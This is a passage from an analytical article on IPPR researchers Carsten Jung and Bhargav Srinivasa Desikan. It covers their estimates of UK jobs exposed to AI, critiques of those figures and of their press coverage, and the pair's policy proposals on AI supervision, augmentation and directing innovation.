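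The largest flows included about 140,000 people from miscellaneous administrative jobs to management in transport and distribution, and 120,000 from customer service to shop work. Elementary administration would receive newcomers equal to more than 75 per cent of its existing workforce, and some hospitality jobs about 50 per cent. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan concluded that there might not be enough similar jobs for everyone, which would push down wages or require people to share the work.

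Similar wording is weak evidence that someone can change jobs. "Barristers and judges" appear on the chart of occupations that would receive displaced workers, although both jobs require years of legal training. The report doesn't compare the predicted moves with moves people actually make. Even with better text matching, the shortage of jobs would still depend on the assumption that demand in the receiving occupations stays fixed.

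### How much the totals depend on the method

GPT-4 was rating its own abilities, and another model could have produced a very different total. Henseke and colleagues gave their nine models the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent depending on the model. When the researchers raised the required time saving from 25 to 50 per cent, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 per cent.

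In both tests, the ranking of jobs was much more stable than their exact scores. IPPR's list of the most exposed occupations is therefore more trustworthy than its totals, because the 40 per cent rule behind the totals depends on each job's exact score.

Lund and colleagues report a similar problem with the 2023 method. When other researchers put its original questions to three newer models, the models' estimates of average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The estimates differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work. *Transformed by AI* has the same weakness. It also applies American task descriptions to British occupations, which assumes that people with matching job titles do the same things.

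IPPR's estimate is 11 per cent if it excludes tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or integration, and 59 per cent if it counts them fully. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle how much weight these tasks should get. Giving them half weight, the usual convention, would put exposure at 35 per cent.

Some of what IPPR called integrated AI has since become ordinary. Mouchel and colleagues' baseline for 2026 is a chatbot that can plan, browse the web and work in office software through the worker's own account. It has no special access to company systems, so part of the 59 per cent still depends on what employers build.

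Full adoption is a stronger assumption. IPPR's scenarios assume that every employer uses AI for every task it speeds up. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) put the share of UK businesses using AI at 34 per cent in mid-2025, counting even those that had given AI only one small task. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan acknowledged that real adoption would vary.

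The assumption about demand matters most, because changing it alone moves the estimate from no job losses to 7.9 million. If AI lets a copywriter produce 30 per cent more, the effect on jobs depends on whether there is demand for the extra copy. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan discussed this limit, but their model doesn't estimate demand. It instead applies the same 40 per cent rule to all exposed tasks. Bellon and colleagues put nearly two-thirds of UK workers in exposed occupations, a share similar to IPPR's, but judged that more than half of those workers were in jobs where AI was likely to make them more productive rather than replace them.

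### "8 million jobs" in the press

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan anticipated some of these objections. They wrote that the scenarios "are not predictions" and called the displacement-only scenario extreme and purely illustrative. IPPR's press office was less careful. It put the extreme case in the title of its press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), and called the worst case "a real possibility" if the government did nothing and companies were left to themselves, although the release did list all six results.

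Fortune (2024) ran a headline about an "AI apocalypse" that could wipe out 8 million jobs, although its article quoted Jung saying that a jobs apocalypse was "not inevitable". Verdict wrote that up to eight million workers could lose their jobs "with current government policy". Jung and Srinivasa Desikan varied only their assumptions about output and staffing between scenarios, and didn't model current policy or any other.

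IPPR repeated the figures in later press releases. In *Revealed*, it described up to 70 per cent of tasks in computer-based roles as open to being "significantly transformed or replaced", although GPT-4 had been asked about speed. In *Overhaul worker rights to prevent AI-driven inequality*, it estimated that up to eight million jobs "could eventually be displaced". Egan (2026) summarised the research more fairly in *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, citing IPPR among the sources for a range from zero to around eight million jobs.

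### UK hiring since the report

UK employers have cut back on hiring, especially of young people. *UK entry-level tech jobs drop by 32% amid ChatGPT rise* (Williams, 2025) reports that the job site Adzuna counted 32 per cent fewer entry-level vacancies by mid-2025 than when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. *Will AI take your graduate job?* (Intergenerational Foundation, 2025) cites a *Financial Times* analysis that found graduate adverts down 75 per cent on June 2019 in banking and finance, and 65 per cent in software development.

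Those falls don't show that AI was responsible. The *Financial Times* comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, and the whole UK job market has weakened since 2022. The Intergenerational Foundation also points to falling graduate recruitment in fields it considers less exposed to AI, including human resources. IPPR had ranked human resources administrators second for exposure, so the same fall could be evidence for or against an AI effect, depending on which exposure ranking one uses.

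Comparisons between more and less exposed jobs are more informative. Egan found that new online job adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by almost 40 per cent since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. Teeselink (2025), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, compared UK firms between 2021 and 2025 and found that highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average. PoliticsHome reports a 5.8 per cent fall in junior positions at these firms. This fits IPPR's expectation that employers would respond mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

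Remote work may explain much of the pattern, because jobs that a language model can help with can often be done from home. *The broken ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied hiring in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. In separate analyses, a large difference in exposure to either AI or home working predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. In a combined analysis, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI mostly disappeared. The two economists suggested that hybrid work makes it harder to train and mentor beginners.

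Henseke and colleagues found much the same in UK job adverts up to mid-2026. Occupations more exposed to AI lost more adverts after 2022, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for home working. Exposure to AI and exposure to home working have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so the data can barely separate their effects. The fall in junior hiring is therefore weak support for IPPR's warning about entry-level jobs, though AI may have contributed to the fall and the warning may prove right.

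Few firms report having cut jobs because of AI. In an official survey cited by Egan, 23 per cent of firms used AI and 4 per cent of those had reduced their workforce because of it, or about 1 per cent of all firms. This is evidence against large-scale redundancies so far. It doesn't rule out IPPR's figure of 545,000 jobs for "here and now" AI, because that figure assumes every employer has adopted the technology. The survey is even less relevant to the figure of 7.9 million, which also assumes integrated AI and no growth in output.

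A newer study of job adverts in 39 countries bears on the 40 per cent rule. Teeselink and Daniel Carey found that two equally exposed jobs can fare quite differently, depending on which of their tasks AI can do, as described in King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Adverts fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations with many tasks open to automation, such as data entry. If that result holds after accounting for home working, a rule that only counts exposed tasks will misclassify some jobs.

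## Policy proposals with Carsten Jung and work after IPPR

IPPR is a centre-left charity founded in 1988. According to the New Statesman's *The Research Brief*, it was once close to the Labour Party's Blairite modernisers and later contributed to more radical economic debates in the Corbyn years. Carsten Jung, a former Bank of England economist, was a senior economist at IPPR when he and Srinivasa Desikan began publishing together in 2023, and was head of AI by April 2025. In three reports, they argued that governments should influence what people use AI for, as well as how quickly it spreads and how safe it is.

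Srinivasa Desikan's views are hard to separate from Jung's. He discussed the 2024 report on television, but IPPR's notice of the interview, *Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan on TalkTV discussing AI*, does not quote him. IPPR's press release for the 2025 report quoted Jung but not Srinivasa Desikan. Jung also developed the same policy ideas alone and, after Srinivasa Desikan left, with another colleague. Jung therefore probably contributed more to the policy argument than Srinivasa Desikan, though the data work closely resembles Srinivasa Desikan's earlier research.

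### Three pillars for the 2023 AI summit

In November 2023 the UK government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. In *Artificial intelligence for public value creation*, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023) called this agenda too narrow and too reliant on companies regulating themselves. They instead proposed an industrial strategy, a supervisor and stronger competition policy.

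The industrial strategy would use subsidies, taxes and public infrastructure to make socially useful AI more profitable. They based this on UK renewable energy policy, which guarantees producers a price. They also suggested a publicly run data service, "a BBC for data", on which companies could build products.

Supervision was the most developed of the three ideas, and it drew on financial regulation. British regulators can examine detailed records of the mortgages that banks hold, which helps them spot trouble in the housing market early. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted an Advanced AI Monitoring Hub that could query AI companies' usage data in a similar way, through a secure software link. If a company reported that its model could write convincing fake reviews, the hub could check whether anyone was using it to do so. The hub would share what it learned with existing regulators and run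 stress tests, for example to see what would happen if an AI system that many organisations rely on failed.

The hub would cover "systemically important" AI. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan listed five criteria: the model's size, its capabilities, its role in significant decisions, its number of users and the sensitivity of its training data. A system would qualify by meeting one criterion "strongly" or several "somewhat", but they set no thresholds. Size has lost the most usefulness as a criterion, because newer small models outperform much larger old ones.

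The comparison with mortgages also has limits. A mortgage record has standard fields, whereas a chatbot conversation is free text and may contain someone's medical history. The hub would have to classify conversations before it could count anything, and Parliament would have to decide how much officials could read. The hub would also miss the use of open-weight models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no data on that use to hand over. Extending the same scrutiny to important open-source developers, as Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted, wouldn't solve this problem.

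On competition, they feared that a few companies would raise prices, give favoured customers early access and use their customers' data to stay ahead. Microsoft had supplied about $13 billion of the $14 billion OpenAI had raised by then. They supported the Competition and Markets Authority's plan to act before a few firms dominated the market, but thought the authority needed more technical staff and legal powers. Parliament strengthened the authority's powers over dominant digital firms in 2024. Powell and Jung (2026) say in *Acceleration is not a strategy* that political support has since weakened. They point out that the government told the authority to give more weight to investment, and that a former Amazon executive now chairs it.

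### The job-centric industrial strategy

In *Transformed by AI*, the 2024 report on exposed jobs, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan applied the same argument to employment. Since job losses in their scenarios depended on how employers used AI, they wanted policy to encourage employers to augment workers rather than displace them. They called this a "job-centric industrial strategy".

Their first proposals were about tax. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, they argued that the tax system favours automation over employing people. They suggested removing that advantage and considering "augmentation subsidies".

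Such a subsidy would be hard to administer. Suppose a law firm buys a drafting tool for its ten paralegals. The tool augments their work if the firm takes on more clients and keeps all ten, but displaces workers if the firm does the same amount of work and doesn't replace the next two who leave. The software invoice is the same in both cases, and the firm may not yet know the outcome when it claims the subsidy. Lower taxes on employment would avoid this problem but cost more, because firms that never planned to cut staff would also benefit.

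They also wanted the government to support jobs that AI is less likely to affect. Green industries could create up to 725,000 jobs by 2030, according to the Climate Change Committee, the government's climate adviser. That is about a sixth of the 4.4 million jobs lost in their central scenario for integrated AI. They accepted that this might not be enough, so they added "social occupations" such as care work and mental health nursing. These jobs already have many vacancies because the pay is low, so the plan would need retraining and higher wages, with much of the money for wages coming from public funds. Jung later told PoliticsHome that market signals often reach workers too late to help them choose what to train for. Without government guidance, he said, the transition "could be quite brutal for some people".

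Their most unusual proposal was ringfencing, which means using rules or incentives to keep people involved in chosen tasks even where AI could do them. In medicine, for example, AI could analyse a scan and suggest a diagnosis, but a doctor would make the final judgement and explain it to the patient. Employers, unions and policymakers would agree which tasks to protect, possibly with the help of citizens' juries, and would review the choices over time.

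Jung and Srinivasa Desikan argued for ringfencing partly on the grounds that high-stakes decisions need accountability and ethical consideration "beyond current AI capabilities". That reason weakens as AI improves, unlike a patient's wish to hear bad news from a person. If AI alone became more accurate than a doctor using AI, ringfencing would harm patients. Regular reviews could detect this, but the proposal includes no test for when to lift the protection.

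Their list of candidates for ringfencing was also very broad, including business strategy in uncertain times, research in new fields, novels and music. Protecting all of these would affect a large share of professional work. They expected ringfenced services to take up more of the economy over time, because AI would make other things cheaper but not these services.

They suggested sharing the gains through taxes on AI or wealth, shorter working hours and a stronger social safety net. They gave no tax rates or costs and left the details to future work.

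### The 2025 database of AI firms

The third report was about the companies that build AI products. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, started from a list of AI organisations compiled by UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. They added 63 firms, including IBM and Palantir, which brought the total to 3,334, of which 3,150 were still in business. (The headline figure is 3,256 firms, and the methodology appendix doesn't explain the difference.)

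The original list had little more than a short description and a location for each firm. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to collect more information from the web, and language models to sort it into categories. They then used GPT-4 to assess how specific each firm's product was. Damp detection for homes counted as specific because it solves a narrow problem in one sector, while "improving business processes with AI analytics" for any customer counted as general. By this measure, 85 per cent of firms offered general solutions and 15 per cent specific ones.

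Jung and Srinivasa Desikan checked the web research for 50 firms by hand and found the summaries accurate. With no errors in 50, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The larger problem is that they checked the summaries but not GPT-4's decisions about which firms were general, which the 85 per cent figure depends on. They called their findings "indicative and experimental".

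Many of the "general" firms also seem to specialise in one sector. Public funding had gone to 22 per cent of all firms, to about 25 per cent of those focused on a single sector and to 8 per cent of those with a very broad focus. If every firm belongs to one of those two groups, about 82 per cent must focus on a single sector. A company that sells general analytics only to hospitals would count towards both the 82 and the 85 per cent.

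IPPR's press release, *First-of-its-kind analysis* (2025), dropped this distinction and described the 85 per cent as firms that don't focus on "specific problems or specific sectors". It also claimed that most firms were not directly contributing to the public good, which the database didn't measure. Whether a product is specific doesn't show whether it benefits the public, since fraud detection for banks could count as specific, while a general transcription tool might save nurses hours of paperwork.

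For health and transport, the researchers had a language model describe each firm's purpose in one sentence. They grouped the descriptions with clustering software and adjusted some groups by hand. Only 12 per cent of specialised health firms worked on prevention, and 9 per cent of transport firms worked on changing how people travel, for example by making it easier to combine buses, trains and bikes. Both figures depend heavily on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

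| Sector | Published result | A broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 24 of 200 firms work on prevention (12%) | 48 of 200 (24%), if half of the 48 diagnostic firms work on early detection |
| Transport | 19 of 211 firms work on changing travel (9%) | 48 of 211 (23%), if the 29 firms improving operational efficiency count too |

The researchers classified a tool that finds breast cancer in mammograms as diagnostics, although public health specialists usually treat screening as prevention. In transport, they measured firms against Labour's aim of an "efficient, integrated and affordable" system but left out firms working on efficiency.

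### Directionism and the case for steering

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan used the database to argue for "directionism", which they contrasted with two other approaches to AI policy.

| Approach | Aim | Typical policies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationism | Make AI better, cheaper and more widely used | Investment, computing power, training |
| Safety-ism | Avoid clearly identified risks | Safety testing, privacy and anti-bias rules |
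| Directionism | Steer AI towards important social problems | Grants, loans and public contracts tied to social goals |

They recommended a government unit to track how organisations use AI. Ministers would also divide broad missions into problems that a company could work on, so "improve healthy life expectancy" might become "improve the food children encounter". Innovate UK, which gives grants to businesses, and the state-owned British Business Bank would link some of their funding to those problems. Public bodies would buy results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of specifying a product in advance.

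The database is weak evidence that the market has left a gap for the government to fill. The study cannot show whether 85 per cent is high, because it does not compare the figure with other countries, earlier years or ordinary software companies. It counts Google DeepMind and a two-person consultancy equally. It also leaves out established organisations that use AI internally, so a bus company that built its own on-demand service would not appear. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan themselves noted that general improvements can add up, as they did when factories adopted electricity.

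Two of the most striking gaps came from the researchers' own priorities. They found no firms in "integrated community health systems" or in "demand-responsive planning" for transport. Clustering software can't produce a group with no members, so they must have added these categories themselves, and both match ideas in earlier IPPR work. Naming what you hope to find is a reasonable way to look for gaps, but an empty category doesn't show that a product would work or that anyone needs it.

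Their economic argument is stronger. If an app prevents a thousand cases of diabetes, much of the saving goes to the NHS and little to the company that made the app, so investors will put too little money into prevention. This would be true whether 12 or 40 per cent of health firms worked on prevention, so the case for public support doesn't depend on the database.

It is harder to judge whether officials can choose the right direction. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan pointed to offshore wind, whose costs fell by more than 60 per cent between 2010 and 2021 with the help of guaranteed prices, and to governments' advance orders for Covid-19 vaccines. In both cases the buyer could measure success, by the price of the electricity or the effectiveness of the vaccine.

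Prevention is much harder to measure. Say that the NHS pays a company for each hospital admission it prevents among 1,000 patients who were admitted three times each last year. Many of them had an unusually bad year, and without any help the average might fall to two. The company would then be paid for 1,000 admissions it did nothing to prevent. To avoid this, the contract would have to compare the patients with a similar group who didn't receive the service. (The figures are invented.)

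The proposals do include some protection against bad choices. Officials would choose the problem and let suppliers find the solution, which requires less technical knowledge than picking a product. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also wanted to begin in areas with clear goals, such as health, and to leave some innovation funding untied. They cited the economists Diane Coyle and Adam Muhtar, who criticised British policymakers for failing to learn from their own industrial policy programmes. These points make a good case for careful trials in health, but a much weaker case for steering the AI industry as a whole.

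Existing public funding is also more targeted than the argument implies, since firms focused on one sector were about three times as likely to have received it as firms with a broad focus.

Business groups have put more emphasis on adoption. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), by the Confederation of British Industry and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, called for AI adoption to become a "national productivity mission", judged by its effect on people's lives. On that view, the general business tools that worried Jung and Srinivasa Desikan could succeed if enough firms used them well. IPPR's press release included a supportive comment from the chief executive of Health Navigator, which predicts hospital admissions, but the comment was about the benefits of the company's own service, not directionism.

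### The government's plan and IPPR's later work

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cited the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) as an example of accelerationism. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan for ministers and published it three months before their report. Much of it fits the label, including a twentyfold increase in public AI computing capacity by 2030 and special zones for data centres. But Clifford also recommended an AI lead for each government mission, national tenders tied to those missions, and the use of public purchasing to shape the market.

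Clifford's example of such a tender was a £21 million NHS fund for AI diagnosis across 66 hospital trusts. That fund already steers AI towards diagnosis, the largest category of specialised health firms in IPPR's database. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where to steer it, and IPPR's preference for prevention rests as much on political judgement as on data.

In April 2026, Powell and Jung argued that directional policy was still an afterthought in both the UK and the EU. They repeated the 85 per cent figure without the earlier warning that the results were experimental. Their proposals brought together much of the previous work, including competition policy, incentives for augmentation and a public fund that would give citizens a share of AI's profits. They also proposed new rules to create markets, such as requiring a growing share of data centres to use AI to shift electricity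 demand away from peak hours.

They also had a better answer to the problem of official judgement, which was to have AI engineers work inside schools, hospitals and local councils. The engineers would test ideas with staff and report back to central government, which would expand the successful ones. Priorities chosen this way would not be "imposed from the top down". A ward manager is more likely than a ministry to know what delays patients' discharge. However, local staff may overlook problems that span several organisations, which are the ones directionism is most meant to solve.

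### The Autonomy Institute and Oxford

Srinivasa Desikan had left IPPR by the time the 2025 report came out, and he has no byline on the 2026 one. He continued to work on AI policy at the Autonomy Institute, which produces data tools and research on economic planning. A draft website for its data unit lists him among six data scientists and engineers. It also mentions a project on 30 million job adverts, a subject close to his earlier research, but doesn't name who worked on it.

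*Their capital at risk*, a report by his colleague Greaves (2025), gives a better idea of the institute's methods. It compared the two most recent annual filings of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Software matched sentences from one year to the next, and a language model then picked out changes that added to the AI risks companies reported. The report found that 380 companies had added or expanded such warnings. Like the 2025 IPPR database, it used language models to sort a large amount of company text into categories, but Greaves is the only named author.

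At Oxford, Srinivasa Desikan studies how the global AI supply chain creates value and how workers in it are treated, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. These workers include people who label training data, make chips or run data centres. His IPPR research, by contrast, was mostly about workers whose jobs AI might change. He also plans to add qualitative methods to his quantitative ones. Interviews could show how a data labeller's pay and conditions depend on contracts further up the chain, which job adverts and company websites rarely reveal.
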